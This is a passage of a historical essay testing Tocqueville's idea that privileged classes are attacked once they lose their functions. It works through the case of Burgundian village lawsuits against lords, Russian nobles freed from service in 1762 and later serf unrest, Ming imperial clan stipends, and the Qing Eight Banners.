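Rural protests against the state far outnumbered those against lords, according to Markoff, who relies on Jean Nicolas's count of disturbances from 1661 to the spring of 1789. Food riots were also frequent in hard times.

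Counts of this kind probably understate the conflict with lords, because villagers had other ways of pursuing it. Clère found no mass risings against lords in the eighteenth century, but he did find continual small attacks on their property and agents from the 1730s onwards. People set fires, slaughtered the lord's pigeons, broke his fences and pulled down the posts that marked his right to judge. Occasionally they murdered a gamekeeper. Their neighbours kept quiet, and the authorities never caught the attackers.

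Villages also sued. The Estates of Burgundy, the provincial assembly, told the king in the 1780s that villages brought about 400 cases a year and spent about 400,000 livres on them. On average, each village brought one case every five years. The Estates said the villages lost 90 per cent of their cases even in a good year. But the Estates wanted tighter control over this litigation, so they had a motive to make it look foolish. Not every case was against a lord, but Root thinks that cases against lords made up much of the increase in litigation and were the most expensive. By Clère's count, three-quarters of the villages around Langres had sued or were suing their lord in 1789.

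Disputes over common woods show the change over time. A royal ordinance of 1669 let a lord claim a third of a village's common woods under a right called *triage*. In one wooded district of Burgundy, according to Marguerite Blocaille's figures, cited by Root, 3 of the 26 claims made before 1719 led to lawsuits, compared with 3 of 8 between 1719 and 1750 and 9 of 14 between 1750 and 1789. The numbers are small, but villagers had become less willing to settle.

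### Paying for walls that protected nobody

Burgundian villagers also had to pay for repairs to the lord's château, under a due called *guet et garde* ("watch and guard"). They had once sheltered behind its walls with their families, animals and grain whenever armies came through. In 1678 France annexed Franche-Comté, the province to the east, which gave Burgundy a buffer against the fighting in Germany, and lords began to turn their fortresses into country houses. This due is a better test of Tocqueville's idea than dues in general because it paid for one particular service, which had visibly ended.

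The villagers used the argument he would have expected. In 1753 two villages told a court that their lord's château had no towers and no room for them all, and asked what good a moat was without a drawbridge. Lawyers for the village of Buffon argued that lords and villagers had originally agreed to the due because they needed each other. They said the lords had seized by force any charge that brought the villagers no benefit. These lawyers evidently expected a judge to understand the idea that a due depends on a service, though they may have written what they thought would win, and lawyers attacked other rights on different grounds.

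The timing fits less well. Between 1716 and 1738, the intendant intervened in 18 disputes over the due, involving 160 villages, and every village ended up paying. Villages began going to court only around 1750. The village of Epoisse paid 1,600 livres for repairs in 1766, even though its castle had been without fortifications for almost a century. When the lord asked for another 2,000 in 1785, the villagers refused because the castle was no longer a fortress.

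Something else must have changed in those nineteen years. Pierre de Saint-Jacob, the leading historian of rural Burgundy, blamed growing poverty among small farmers, who could find nothing to rent because lords let their land in large blocks to rich tenants. Root accepts that times were hard, but objects that poverty doesn't explain how villagers paid for lawyers. He also doesn't think that lords provoked the lawsuits by raising their dues. He found little evidence that dues rose in the twenty years before 1789, which supports Doyle's doubts about an aristocratic reaction. Dues had risen much more in the seventeenth century, when villagers resisted less.

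Root's own answer begins with the price of firewood, which rose in France by an estimated 91 per cent between 1726 and 1787. Many villages owned forests, but the intendants did not let them share out the proceeds from the wood among households. The money piled up in village funds, and lawsuits were one of the few ways to spend it. As one official remarked, "The inhabitants of Thorey have forests, consequently they have lawsuits." The number of lawyers was also growing, and they needed work. A village could sue once two lawyers had declared its case sound.

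Royal intendants encouraged villages to challenge their lords' demands, and regularly advised them to inspect a lord's title deeds before agreeing to pay. At Missery, where the lord had converted his château at the villagers' expense, 43 inhabitants asked to drop their case. The intendant refused because he believed the lord had bullied them into asking, and he told the rest to continue at the village's expense. The villagers lost the case in 1783.

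The intendants wanted to settle claims permanently, and they wanted to keep villages solvent because the crown borrowed against the taxes it expected villages to pay. They did not intend to start a revolution. The leverage mechanism fits this situation better than the legitimacy mechanism, because villagers no longer needed the lord's protection and the crown, a stronger protector, was competing with him for their income.

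Root found that the growth of the central state had strengthened village assemblies in Burgundy, not turned them into an empty show as Tocqueville thought. Officials gave the assemblies fixed procedures, required everyone to take part and defended the villages' common land. English villagers also had grievances against their landlords but had no such assemblies, and Root suggests that this is why they resisted individually while the French resisted together.

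### What survives of Tocqueville's explanation

Some of the lords' contemporaries described them much as Tocqueville later did. The marquis d'Argenson wrote in 1735 that only the shadow of the seigneurie remained, but that it was still annoying and harmful. Alfred Cobban quotes him in *The Attack on Seigniorial Rights* (1999) and asks who led the attack on these rights. Cobban cites Georges Lefebvre, a leading historian of the Revolution, who held that the urban middle class had no intention of attacking them until 14 July 1789.

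Tocqueville was right that lords had lost their role as protectors, and that this made their dues harder to defend. The case is strongest for *guet et garde*. He was wrong to treat the whole nobility as idle, since nobles still commanded the army and, in some regions, owned courts that villagers needed. His claim that peasants hated their lords above all others does not fit the spring of 1789, when peasants complained about and rioted against the royal tax collector more often than their lords. Decades passed between the end of a service and the first refusal to pay for it, which suggests that the lords' loss of function gave villagers an argument, which they used once they had money, lawyers and an ally.

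It also doesn't explain the summer of 1789, when lords went from a secondary complaint to a principal target in a few months. Markoff (1996), in *The Abolition of Feudalism*, argues that peasants and legislators pushed each other to go further, and that seigneurial rights became central to the Revolution as it unfolded. Clère puts more weight on the villagers' hopes. The king had asked them what was wrong, and they expected him to do something about it. When more than two months of debate at Versailles had produced nothing on dues, they acted for themselves.

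By then the lords had also lost much of their protection. When villages sued, the royal courts had usually upheld the lords' claims, even if the lords did little for the village. In July 1789 peasants went to the châteaux instead of the courts. The lords still had some defenders, and around Mâcon improvised tribunals and royal provosts hanged 33 peasants. But the National Assembly did not dare to call in the army, because the king commanded it and the deputies were afraid he would use it against them.

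## What followed when Russia released its nobles from service in 1762?

On 18 February 1762, Peter III freed Russian nobles from compulsory service to the state but let them keep their serfs, the peasants whom the law bound to a noble's estate and obliged to work for him or pay him. Because the date is known, the effects are easier to trace than in France, where lords lost their duties too gradually for historians to date the loss. If people turn on a privileged class when it stops earning its privileges, serfs should have turned on nobles soon after 1762.

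### Serfs worked so that nobles could serve

Moscow's rulers paid their soldiers and officials in land. Land earned nothing without people to work it, and peasants could leave for empty land elsewhere, so the state gradually stopped them from moving. Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen (2015), in *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?*, a study of peasant unrest, write that serfdom was originally justified as a way to support the nobles, who by law had to serve the tsar. The British journalist Donald Mackenzie Wallace gave the same explanation in *Russia* and described serfdom as part of a system in which every class owed service.

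Peter I, who ruled until 1725, enforced the nobles' side of this bargain strictly. They had to serve in the army, the navy or the administration until they were too old or ill to go on, and he accepted no other excuse (Fedyukin, 2015, *From Passions to Ambitions*). His Table of Ranks of 1722 set out fourteen grades of service. A man's standing depended largely on the grade he had reached, and a commoner who climbed high enough became a hereditary noble. Peter also tried to stop generals from promoting their relatives. From 1714, they could promote an officer ahead of his seniors only if his fellow officers certified that he deserved it.

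Peter the Great's successors reduced the nobles' duties and increased their power over serfs. In 1731 the crown recognised service estates as full hereditary property. In 1736 it limited service to 25 years and let a father with two or more sons keep one at home. When a Turkish war ended in 1739, so many nobles applied to retire that the government had to suspend the limit. In 1760 lords gained the right to banish serfs to Siberia. The bargain between crown and nobles had therefore been moving in the nobles' favour for a generation before Peter III released them from compulsory service.

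### What the nobles received

In *Peter III's Manifesto Freeing Nobles from Obligatory Service, 1762* (an English translation), Peter III recalls that his grandfather, Peter I, had to force nobles to serve and study, but claims that they had since become educated and zealous, so force was no longer necessary. According to Fedyukin, Peter I expected nobles to follow their selfish passions unless rules restrained them, while later officials thought that fair promotion and rewards could put noble ambition to use. A government that believed this could end compulsory service and still expect to find officers.

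The manifesto let nobles leave the service, travel abroad and work for friendly foreign rulers, but with exceptions. Officers could not ask to resign during a campaign or in the three months before one, according to the Presidential Library's *Issue of the Manifesto on Freedoms of the Nobility*. Nobles who had not reached officer rank had to serve twelve years first. The government could recall nobles from abroad and take the property of those who did not return. The emperor could still summon nobles personally in an emergency. Nobles also had to educate their sons and choose fifty of their number each year for duty at two government offices.

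Peter told loyal Russians to despise nobles who did nothing useful, and he barred such nobles from court. He evidently saw that an idle nobility would be hard to defend. But he did not say what serfs should now owe their masters. He mentioned serfs in the manifesto only as a measure of wealth, in a rule that nobles with fewer than 1,000 of them should send their sons to the cadet school.

Catherine II, who overthrew Peter that summer, confirmed the nobles' freedom from service in 1785. *Catherine II's Charter of the Nobility (1785)* also protected them from corporal punishment, gave them the right to trial by other nobles and confirmed that they could buy villages. Article 20 still traced their privileges to service and, on paper, required every noble to serve whenever the autocrat called, and to give his life if necessary.

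### Kluchevsky's argument

The Russian historian Vasily Kluchevsky argued in *A History of Russia* that releasing one class from its obligations called for releasing the others. He thought the old order had been harsh but at least equitable, because everyone worked for the state. After 1762 the nobles worked for themselves and still received the labour of their serfs.

Kluchevsky divided a lord's authority over his serfs into two parts. As the state's agent, the lord policed them and collected their taxes. That authority came with his compulsory service and should have ended with it. The lord also owned the land, but he had held it on condition of service, and the peasants had their own right to use it. Kluchevsky argued that if the lord's ownership survived the end of his service, the peasants' right of use should have survived too. The serfs should therefore have gained personal freedom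 and kept the use of their fields.

Alexander II freed the serfs on 19 February 1861. Russian Life's *1861* (2016) retells Kluchevsky's joke that a manifesto freeing them was the obvious next step after the nobles' release in 1762, but that Russians are always late, so it took ninety-nine years and a day.

This is an argument about what justice required, and it may not reflect what anyone at the time wanted. Many nobles drew the opposite conclusion, that the land they had once held as pay for service was now simply their property. When Prince D. A. Golitsyn, a friend of Voltaire, proposed letting peasants own property, other nobles accused him of wanting to give away their land. He replied that he had meant no such thing, because the land belonged to the nobles and taking it would be unjust.

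### Did serfs reason the same way?

Kluchevsky saw the peasant risings of Catherine's early reign as attempts to win by force the freedom that nobles had already won. On 3 July 1762, less than five months after the manifesto that released the nobles, Catherine II complained in *Two Decrees* that false rumours had led peasants to stop obeying their lords. A recurring rumour in the Russian countryside was that the tsar had already freed the serfs and the nobles were hiding the decree.

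But serfs could have hoped for freedom without linking serfdom to noble service. Earlier in 1762 Peter III had also taken the Church's peasants under state control. Moon, in *Rural Reforms 1762–1855*, agrees that the end of compulsory service removed the original reason for serfdom, but adds that the Church measure set a precedent for moving peasants from other masters to the state. Serfs who heard of it might have expected the state to take them over next.

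Emelian Pugachev, a Cossack who claimed to be Peter III and to have escaped his murderers, led the largest rising, from 1773 to 1775. The claim had an obvious appeal for anyone who believed that Peter had meant to free the serfs after the nobles. But the revolt began with the grievances of Cossacks on the southern frontier. Morgan, in *Pugachev's Use of Propaganda and Agitation as Tactical and Strategic Weapons*, traces how Pugachev widened its appeal from his own cause to the Cossacks' and then to that of the oppressed population at large.

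In July 1774 Pugachev promised serfs freedom, land without payment, and an end to the poll tax and military conscription, and said they would belong to the crown alone. He told them to seize and hang the nobles, and his followers killed well over a thousand, including women and children. But he accused the nobles of cruelty and greed, and did not dwell on the fact that they had stopped serving. He also accepted nobles and officers who joined his army, which suggests that he still had a place for nobles who would serve him as tsar.

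Serfs did connect service with freedom during the Crimean War of 1853 to 1856. Some tried to enlist because they had heard, falsely, that joining the militia would free them. Serfs also told their masters, "We are yours, but the land is ours", and believed the tsar had granted the lords' power over them. These beliefs resemble Kluchevsky's argument, since a tsar can take back what he granted in return for service. But they don't show that the manifesto of 1762 caused the revolt of 1773.

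### The nobles were less idle than the law allowed

The richest and most influential nobles had little reason to retire early, because service brought rank and access to the court. A fifth of the nobles discharged between 1762 and 1771 became civil officials, according to Irina Faizova's figures, cited by the Russian historian Chernikov. He also reports that former soldiers filled roughly three-quarters or more of the senior posts in local offices during the eighteenth century. Most of the discharged nobles presumably went home, although some would have been old or ill enough to leave under the previous rules.

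Nobles who went home still did some work for the state. A lord collected his serfs' poll tax and was responsible for its payment, supplied recruits to the army, punished offenders and was supposed to feed his serfs after a bad harvest. In France, royal officials had taken over most of this work, but the Russian crown had too few officials to do the same. Apart from the help in bad years, serfs gained little from a lord who taxed, conscripted and flogged them. The legitimacy mechanism therefore suggests that nobles were in danger, but the leverage mechanism suggests that they were fairly secure, because the crown still needed them.

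Pugachev's revolt made the crown depend even more on the nobles. Robert Jones, in *The Emancipation of the Russian Nobility*, argues that Catherine first tried to govern through a bureaucracy and ignored the decline of the provincial nobles, until the revolt changed her mind. In 1775 she reorganised provincial government and gave local nobles a leading part in it. Kluchevsky doubted that they ever took the work seriously. Still, an attack on the nobles had led the state to give them new functions, contrary to the simple version of the argument.

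### Why did serfdom last another century?

Rulers had good reason to fear their nobles. Noble guards officers had put Catherine on the throne, and Kluchevsky thought this tied her to their interests. Her son Paul tried in 1797 to limit serfs' labour for their lords to three days a week. Conspirators murdered him in 1801. According to one account that Finkel and colleagues cite, they did so partly because his decrees on a minimum allotment of land for serfs had angered the nobility. Serfdom was also profitable for landowners. Later tsars tried reforms where resistance was weaker. They freed the Baltic serfs between 1816 and 1819, but without land, and improved the position of peasants on state land from 1837.

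Finkel and colleagues call the Crimean War the main catalyst for general emancipation. Defeat showed how backward Russia had become, and wartime conscription provoked unrest. In 1856 Alexander II told the Moscow nobles that it was better to end serfdom from above than to wait for it to end from below. The war explains the date of the reform far better than the manifesto of 1762 does, because emancipation came 99 years after the manifesto and so must have had other causes. At most, the end of compulsory service left serfdom's defenders without their best argument when the crisis came.

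### Unrest after emancipation

Just before the reform, nobles' serfs made up about 35 per cent of the empire's population, according to Moon's book *The Abolition of Serfdom in Russia*. Alexander hoped that freeing them would prevent a revolt. Finkel and colleagues tested whether it did, using a chronicle of peasant disturbances that Soviet historians compiled from archives. They coded every entry from 1851 to 1871 by who took part, what they did and the cause, if given. Their main sample has 3,615 events in 45 provinces.

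Finkel and colleagues compared serfs with peasants on state and royal land, whom the reform did not directly affect. They measured how much unrest changed in each group from before 1861 to after, then took the difference between the two changes. This removes any influence that was equal in both groups, such as a bad harvest or a change in police reporting might have been.

The most common events were refusals, in which peasants would not work, pay or accept the terms of their liberation. Among serfs and former serfs, refusals rose by 720 per cent in 1861 and 1862 compared with the previous decade, from about one per province a year to more than nine. Refusals among the other peasants did not change significantly. Theft and violence by former serfs also rose, by about two events per province a year. After 1862, refusals by former serfs fell to about a fifth below their earlier level.

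The increase in unrest remained large when Finkel and colleagues used only one archive, drawn mainly from the political police, and when they compared 1861 and 1862 with just the three years before. These checks matter because Soviet historians might have searched harder for unrest around the emancipation, and officials reported it more often from 1858.

Of the 387 disturbances in those two years that concerned liberation, 350 were about its terms. Peasants had to pay for land they thought was already theirs. The state did not know who farmed what, so it let the landowners draft the charters that fixed each village's land and obligations. By the start of 1863, about half of the 73,195 charters in force still had no peasant signatures. Some peasants refused to believe that the tsar's manifesto was genuine, and others waited for a "second liberation". Unrest over the terms was worst where fertile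 soil made the land most worth fighting for and where village communes already organised work on the lord's fields. The army sent more than 80 regiments to restore order.

In *The Tocqueville Paradox*, Finkel and Gehlbach model how this can happen. In their model, people treat a promised reform as a contract and are more likely to rebel when the local elites who carry it out deliver less than the ruler promised. A more ambitious reform makes those elites concede more, but it also makes rebellion more likely. This can happen even if the elite is not idle. Former serfs were angry because nobles had too much power over the reform, which is closer to Miller's account of France than to Tocqueville's. The causes recorded before 1861 similarly include labour dues, brutal treatment and the wish to escape serf status, but Finkel and colleagues have no category for complaints that nobles had stopped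 serving.

### The attack on noble land

Nobles kept large estates and many of their privileges after 1861, while most former serfs got poorer, scattered plots, as the Carnegie Moscow Center notes. In the revolution of 1905 to 1907, peasants looted and burned thousands of manor houses. They began seizing estates again in 1917, and that October the new Bolshevik government abolished private landed estates without compensation.

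The timing of these attacks matches the state of the army more closely than the nobles' loss of duties. Pugachev rebelled while much of the army was fighting Turkey. In 1905 Russia was losing a war with Japan, and in 1917 soldiers were deserting and going home to claim land. In 1861, by contrast, the government had enough loyal troops to suppress the unrest, and the nobles kept their estates.

By 1917 many nobles had sold their land, often to merchants and better-off peasants. Villagers seized land from these buyers too, and made neighbours who had left the commune to farm independently give back their fields. Those neighbours worked their own land and had never held a noble's privileges, so desire for land explains the seizures better than anger at nobles who no longer served.

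## How did the Ming dynasty's idle princes become a fiscal burden?

Russian nobles wanted the release from state service that Peter III gave them, but the emperors of China's Ming dynasty (1368–1644) took duties away from relatives who would rather have kept them. The emperors then barred those relatives from most other work and paid them in grain. This created a class with an income and no function, and within two centuries the state owed it more than it could pay.

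### From frontier commanders to pensioners

The dynasty's founder, Zhu Yuanzhang, set up fiefs for his 26 sons, according to The China Project's *When princedoms (almost) ruled China* (2023). He stationed nine of the princes on the frontiers, where some commanded garrisons of up to 20,000 men. When Zhu died in 1398, his grandson inherited the throne and tried to disarm these uncles. One of them, the Prince of Yan, rebelled and took the throne in 1402 as the Yongle emperor.

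Yongle had won the throne as an armed prince, so he moved the other princes away from the frontiers. He sent the Prince of Ning, whose support had been essential to his victory, to the southern city of Nanchang without a garrison. Later emperors tightened the restrictions after another prince rebelled in 1426. By the sixteenth century, members of the imperial clan could not farm, trade, sit the civil service examinations or leave their city without permission.

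The bans were meant to prevent rebellion, since a man with no troops, business or official post would struggle to raise an army. A later Prince of Ning revolted in 1519 after persuading the court to restore his guards. The emperors were therefore partly paying their relatives to stay harmless, which also protected taxpayers from another civil war. That might justify supporting a few princes close to the throne, but it is a weak reason to support tens of thousands of distant cousins.

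### A stipend for every son

In 1376 the dynasty's founder promised each prince 50,000 *shi* of grain a year (a *shi* was about 100 litres). By 1395 he had cut this to 10,000, but he did not change the rules of inheritance. A prince's heir became a prince, and his younger sons became princes of a lower grade, with 2,000 *shi*. Their younger sons became generals, with 1,000. The ranks continued down to the eighth, a lowest-grade lieutenant with 200 *shi*, whose sons all inherited the same rank.

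Suppose each man has two sons who survive him, and count only the newest generation:

| Generation after the first prince | Men | Stipends (*shi* a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 12,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 19,600 |
| 5 | 32 | 36,800 |
| 7 | 128 | 73,200 |

At first the bill grows much more slowly than the family, because most sons hold lower ranks than their fathers. But as more of the men hold the lowest rank, the bill comes closer to doubling every generation, as the family does.

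The clan grew about as fast as it would have if each man had two sons. Xu Guangqi, a scholar who later became a senior minister, reported that it had 62,000 living members in 1594 and at least 80,000 in 1604. It was growing by about 2.6 per cent a year, fast enough to double every 27 years. His counts include women, but daughters of the clan and their husbands also received stipends.

Meanwhile, the land tax fell from about 29 million *shi* in 1393 to less than 27 million in 1578. Deng (2021), in *Ultra-low Tax Regime in Imperial China, 1368-1911*, describes public finance throughout this period as minimal. *明代中国的税负及其财政危机的均衡分析*, an economic analysis of Ming taxes, attributes deficits at every level of government to low tax rates that stayed fixed for long periods. A state that taxed more could have supported the clan for longer, but no fixed revenue can keep up with a compounding cost.

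### Lin Run's figures

In 1562 a censor named Lin Run, whose job was to criticise the government's conduct, told the throne that nothing in the empire was more worrying than the clan's stipends. He wrote that the provinces sent 4 million *shi* of grain to the capital each year but owed the princely houses 8.53 million. Shanxi, in the north, kept 1.52 million *shi* for local use and owed its clansmen 3.12 million. Henan kept 843,000 and owed 1.92 million. All the grain each province kept would have covered less than half of what it owed the clan, and the provinces also had to pay officials and soldiers from it.

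By Lin Run's total, stipends in 1562 already came to about a third of the land tax. If they had grown as fast as the clan later did, they would have equalled the entire land tax by about 1607. Lower-ranking descendants received smaller stipends, which would have delayed that date but not prevented it.

Lin Run's figure of 3.12 million *shi* for Shanxi in 1562 looks too high. In 1534 Guan Huaili, an official in the revenue ministry's oversight office, had put the stipends of the province's three princely houses at 956,000 *shi*. *無罪而罰* ("Punished Without a Crime") (Yang 楊, 2024), a study of one poor clansman's life, quotes his report. To reach Lin Run's figure, the bill would have had to grow by 4.3 per cent a year. At the clan's later rate of growth it would have been about 2 million, which was still more than Shanxi had. Lin Run may have counted people whom Guan left out, or chosen the most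 alarming figure because he wanted reform.

### Paying in paper

Emperors began to pay less than they owed long before Lin Run wrote. They converted large parts of the stipends into paper money that was practically worthless. *Poverty in the Imperial Clan* (Ha 2026) examines 143 petitions for higher stipends that clansmen submitted between 1411 and 1490. Most asked for the paper portion to be changed back into rice. The court made some temporary grants and paid some stipends in silver, but in 1490 it banned the petitions without reforming the system.

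New rules in the 1560s made the conversion more systematic. According to a Jiangxi provincial gazetteer that Yang cites, generals were to receive 30 per cent of their stipend in grain and the rest in notes, and lieutenants 40 per cent in grain. From 1583 the state paid the converted part in silver, at 0.02 tael for each *shi* (a tael was a little over an ounce). A general entitled to 600 *shi* would have received 180 *shi* of grain and 8.4 taels. If rice cost half a tael per *shi*, the silver would have bought about 17 *shi* more, leaving him with roughly a third of his nominal stipend.

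The state also failed to deliver all the grain it owed the clan. In Shanxi in 1534, officials owed 956,000 *shi* but had assigned only 842,000 *shi* of tax to cover it, so the clan could have received at most 88 per cent even if every taxpayer had paid in full. On Lin Run's figures, that limit had fallen to 49 per cent by 1562. Both percentages are for one province, and the share the state paid across the empire was probably lower still once paper money and arrears are counted. Lin Run's 8.53 million *shi* is therefore the amount the state had promised, which was far more than the clan cost it.

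### Why did it take so long to let them work?

The obvious remedy was to let poor clansmen earn a living. In 1568 the writer and official Wang Shizhen proposed ending stipends for the sons of the lowest generals. Instead, he would have given them money for a house, excused them from labour service and let them farm, trade or sit the examinations. He argued that the existing rules imprisoned people in one city although they had committed no crime. He wrote that some clansmen hanged themselves along with their families, and others changed their names to do forbidden work.

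A prince in Jiangxi suggested freezing the total stipend budget instead and dividing it among all the descendants. This would have capped the treasury's spending, but each member's share would have halved every 27 years because the clan was doubling at that rate. The prince saw this, so he also wanted clansmen to be allowed to take official posts, where they would draw a salary in place of a stipend.

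The court adopted neither plan at the time. Yang suspects that many clansmen opposed Wang's plan because they preferred an income for doing nothing. Officials were also nervous about giving the emperor's relatives any public power. In 1589 the Ministry of Rites agreed that respected elders should supervise the clans, and it acknowledged that poor members were dying in bad harvests. But it still would not open the examinations.

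Yang's subject, a poet known to his friends as Zhu Zongliang, was born in 1530, a sixth-generation descendant of the first Prince of Ning. As a boy he studied for examinations that the law did not let him take. He wrote poems about having a lord's rank and a poor man's house. He hoped to become one of the new supervisors, but lost to another candidate. The government opened the examinations in 1606, when he was 76 and bedridden, and he died the next year.

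### Rich princes and poor cousins

The lowest-ranking members of the clan were poor while those at the top were very rich, partly because they depended on different sources of income. A lieutenant relied on grain from the provincial stores and had to wait behind soldiers and officials to get it. A great prince also had land. Before his revolt, the Prince of Ning took fields and houses around Nanchang by force, bought others at a fraction of their value and forged deeds to cover the transactions. An emperor could also give a favourite son an estate without asking whether the provincial stores could support it.

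Senior princes also controlled access to stipends. A clansman needed the prince in charge of his house to forward the request for his son's title, and without a title the boy had no stipend. The same Prince of Ning blocked another man's inheritance because the man refused to pay a bribe. So when money ran short, the people with the least claim on the court's attention lost their stipends, and most of them had no other income.

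This only partly fits the cost mechanism. The ministers did cut the stipends, but by underpaying them rather than abolishing any, so the state still legally owed the full amount. They also cut where resistance was weakest rather than where they could have saved the most.

### Did the stipends help bring the dynasty down?

The dynasty collapsed in 1644 after years of war with the Manchus in the north-east and rebellion at home. Contemporaries had warned for a century that the clan would ruin the treasury, but other costs grew faster than the clan's stipends in the last decades, and the state could not be bankrupted by stipends it failed to pay.

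Most historians of Ming finances blame military spending for the dynasty's fiscal collapse. *邊鎮糧餉* (Lai 賴, 2007), a study of frontier supplies from 1531 to 1602, largely supports the old saying that the Ming fell because of border defence. The later war against the Manchus in Liaodong brought three surcharges on the land tax, which scholars have long blamed for the final collapse, as Shi (時, 2019) notes in *明末地方軍費管理の一考察*.

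The war also left other troops without pay. *崇禎初年戶部財政與西北秦晉邊鎮的軍餉供應 (1628-1633)* (Peng 彭, 2023) shows that the revenue ministry sent its limited money to Liaodong, while garrisons in Shanxi and Shaanxi went short every year. When the Manchus threatened Beijing in the winter of 1629, these garrisons sent soldiers to help. The government failed to feed them, and many deserted and joined the rebellions in the north-west.

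The weather was bad too. Chinese scholars cited by Worldcrunch estimate that northern China cooled by 1.18 °C between the 1610s and the 1650s. They think the drought of 1627 to 1642 was very likely eastern China's most persistent since the year 500. Silver imports may also have fallen around 1640, which would have made taxes harder to pay, though historians disagree about how much this mattered.

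The clan strained some places more than it strained the national finances. Shanxi had to feed both princely houses and frontier garrisons, so grain that went to one was not available for the other. Gu (顾, 2016), in *明朝的宗室困局与北疆危机*, argues that unpaid clansmen and unpaid soldiers made each other's position worse. In the 1540s Zhu Chongzhuo, a clansman in the frontier city of Datong, plotted a revolt, and according to Gu only an accident stopped him. The founder had put his sons on that frontier to guard it, but their descendants had become one of the dangers to it, even though the emperors had disarmed them.

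### Luoyang, Xiangyang and Kaifeng

Rebels did attack princes in the last years of the dynasty, and the most famous case looks like an example of the legitimacy mechanism. Early in 1641, the rebel leader Li Zicheng captured Luoyang, in Henan, and killed the Prince of Fu, an uncle of the reigning emperor. The prince's father had granted him 20,000 *qing* of land, on paper about 1,200 square kilometres, and had spent a fortune on his wedding and palace. According to the dynasty's official history, compiled under its successor, soldiers passing through the city complained that the palace held millions while they were going to die hungry. A retired minister urged the prince to spend his money on the defence, with little success. During the siege, some of the garrison changed sides and opened a gate. Li then gave the prince's grain to the starving.

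The soldiers judged the prince much as Tocqueville's peasants judged a lord, by comparing what he had with what he did for them. But they were also hungry, and the palace had plenty of the food and silver Li needed. Li would have had reason to seize them even from a useful prince. He also killed officials who were still doing their jobs, as well as the retired minister who had tried to organise the city's defence.

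In the same year another rebel, Zhang Xianzhong, took Xiangyang and killed the prince who lived there. Zhang reportedly told the prince that he would behead him to bring about the death of Yang Sichang, the minister commanding the campaign against Zhang, because the emperor would execute a minister who lost a prince. If the story is true, Zhang killed the prince because the emperor still valued him.

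Li also attacked Kaifeng, home of the Prince of Zhou, in 1641. Both princes were rich and neither had governed anything, but the Prince of Zhou gave the city's defenders 500,000 taels from his own treasury and offered 50 taels for each rebel killed. The soldiers held the city, which fell only when the Yellow River flooded it the following year. Kaifeng also had strong walls and an able commander, so the silver may not have decided the siege.

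## What became of the Manchu garrisons once they could no longer fight?

Unlike the Ming emperors, who paid their relatives to stay unarmed, the Manchus, who invaded China in 1644 and ruled it as the Qing dynasty, paid a hereditary army. They kept paying it long after other soldiers had taken over most of the fighting. In 1911 revolutionaries killed thousands of these hereditary soldiers and their families. Resentment of a class that no longer earned its pay may explain part of the killing, but the revolutionaries also hated the Manchus as foreign conquerors, and they spared them in some cities while massacring them in others.

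### The Eight Banners

In 1615 Nurhaci, the chief who united the tribes later called Manchus, sorted them into eight groups called banners, each with its own flag. His son added Mongol and Chinese banners. Membership was hereditary and included women and children as well as soldiers. By the end of the nineteenth century, people used "Manchu" for anyone in the banners, whatever their ancestry. Edward Rhoads (2000) uses the word the same way in *Manchus and Han*, a history of relations between the Manchus and China's ethnic majority, the Han.

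A bannerman could be a soldier, an official or a farmer, but the law barred him from trade and other work. He could not marry a Han woman. A bannerman in a provincial garrison usually needed permission to go more than about seven miles from it. Roughly half the soldiers were in Beijing and the rest in ninety-one garrisons. In most large Chinese cities with a garrison, the soldiers and their families lived in a separate walled quarter. A cavalry private in Beijing received 36 taels of silver and about 22 *shi* of grain a year. Banner pay was at least twice that of the Green Standard, a Han army.

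Rhoads estimates that the late Qing had about 300,000 banner soldiers, including 40,000 in frontier detachments, and six million banner people altogether, slightly more than 1 per cent of the population. The estimate of six million may well be too high. He multiplied the number of soldiers by twenty, a ratio that comes largely from Manchuria, where many banner families farmed. His own figures for the garrisons at Xi'an and Jingzhou imply only three to five people for each soldier.

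Paying 260,000 regular soldiers at a private's rate would have cost about 9.4 million taels of silver a year, not counting grain. That was roughly a fifth of the government's regular revenue in the later eighteenth century, which was a little over 40 million taels. The estimate is rough because officers earned more than privates and soldiers in Manchuria earned less. By 1911, when people attacked the banners, the government had cut the stipends and was budgeting for revenue of about 300 million taels, so the soldiers' silver had probably fallen to 2 or 3 per cent of revenue.

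### How other armies took over

Bannermen last did most of the fighting in a war in the 1750s, when the Qing conquered Xinjiang, in the far north-west. They achieved little against the White Lotus rebels of 1796 to 1804. The government came to rely on the Green Standard army, then on local militias, and finally on regional armies under Han commanders. These regional armies grew up during the war of 1851 to 1864 against the Taiping, rebels who held much of central China.

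Meanwhile most bannermen kept training for an older kind of war. The emperors regarded riding and archery as the essence of being Manchu. In 1820 the Jiaqing emperor told soldiers in Manchuria to hunt with bows instead of muskets. The court gave some units rifles and cannon, but only in the second half of the century.

Even so, the banners had not stopped fighting altogether. When the British attacked Zhenjiang during the First Opium War (1839–42), its bannermen fought to the death. In 1853 the Nanjing garrison held off the Taiping for thirteen days. The Taiping believed they had a divine mission to kill Manchus, and after taking the city they killed more than 30,000 banner people, according to a later investigation by the Han commander Zeng Guofan. The victims had just been defending the city, so they had not given up their military function.

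### More sons than posts

The Ming had given every clansman's son a stipend, but the Qing kept the number of soldiers' posts more or less fixed. Population growth therefore impoverished the banner families rather than the treasury. In three Manchurian families whose genealogies survive, only about a tenth of the men ever became soldiers or officials. In the cities, men without posts could not farm and had to live on their relatives' pay. The novelist Lao She, whose father was a palace guard, recalled that his family spent each month's silver on its debts and then needed credit again.

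Officials called this the problem of the Eight Banners' livelihood. Emperors cancelled debts, bought back mortgaged land, created junior posts and moved families to empty land in Manchuria. The Qianlong emperor, who reigned from 1735 to 1796, also released many Chinese bannermen from the system, and in the provinces Manchus and Mongols from Beijing took their places. The court removed the Chinese bannermen first because they ranked lower; nothing suggests that they had been idler than their replacements. After the Taiping war the court was short of money, so it cut the remaining soldiers' stipends by 30 to 40 per cent and replaced grants for weddings and funerals with loans.

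### Why did the reforms stall?

In 1865 an edict allowed banner people to leave the system and earn their own living. Officials never carried it out, and Rhoads finds no evidence that many people asked to leave. Banner people had good reasons to stay. They could still hope for a soldier's post, and they got lighter punishments in court and easier entry to government jobs.

In 1898 an official named Zhang Yuanji proposed leaving soldiers' posts empty as they fell vacant and teaching unemployed bannermen a trade. On 14 September the emperor announced that he would relax the ban on bannermen doing other work. Lao She's relatives were horrified at the idea of supporting themselves. A week after the announcement, the empress dowager Cixi put the emperor under house arrest and ended his reforms.

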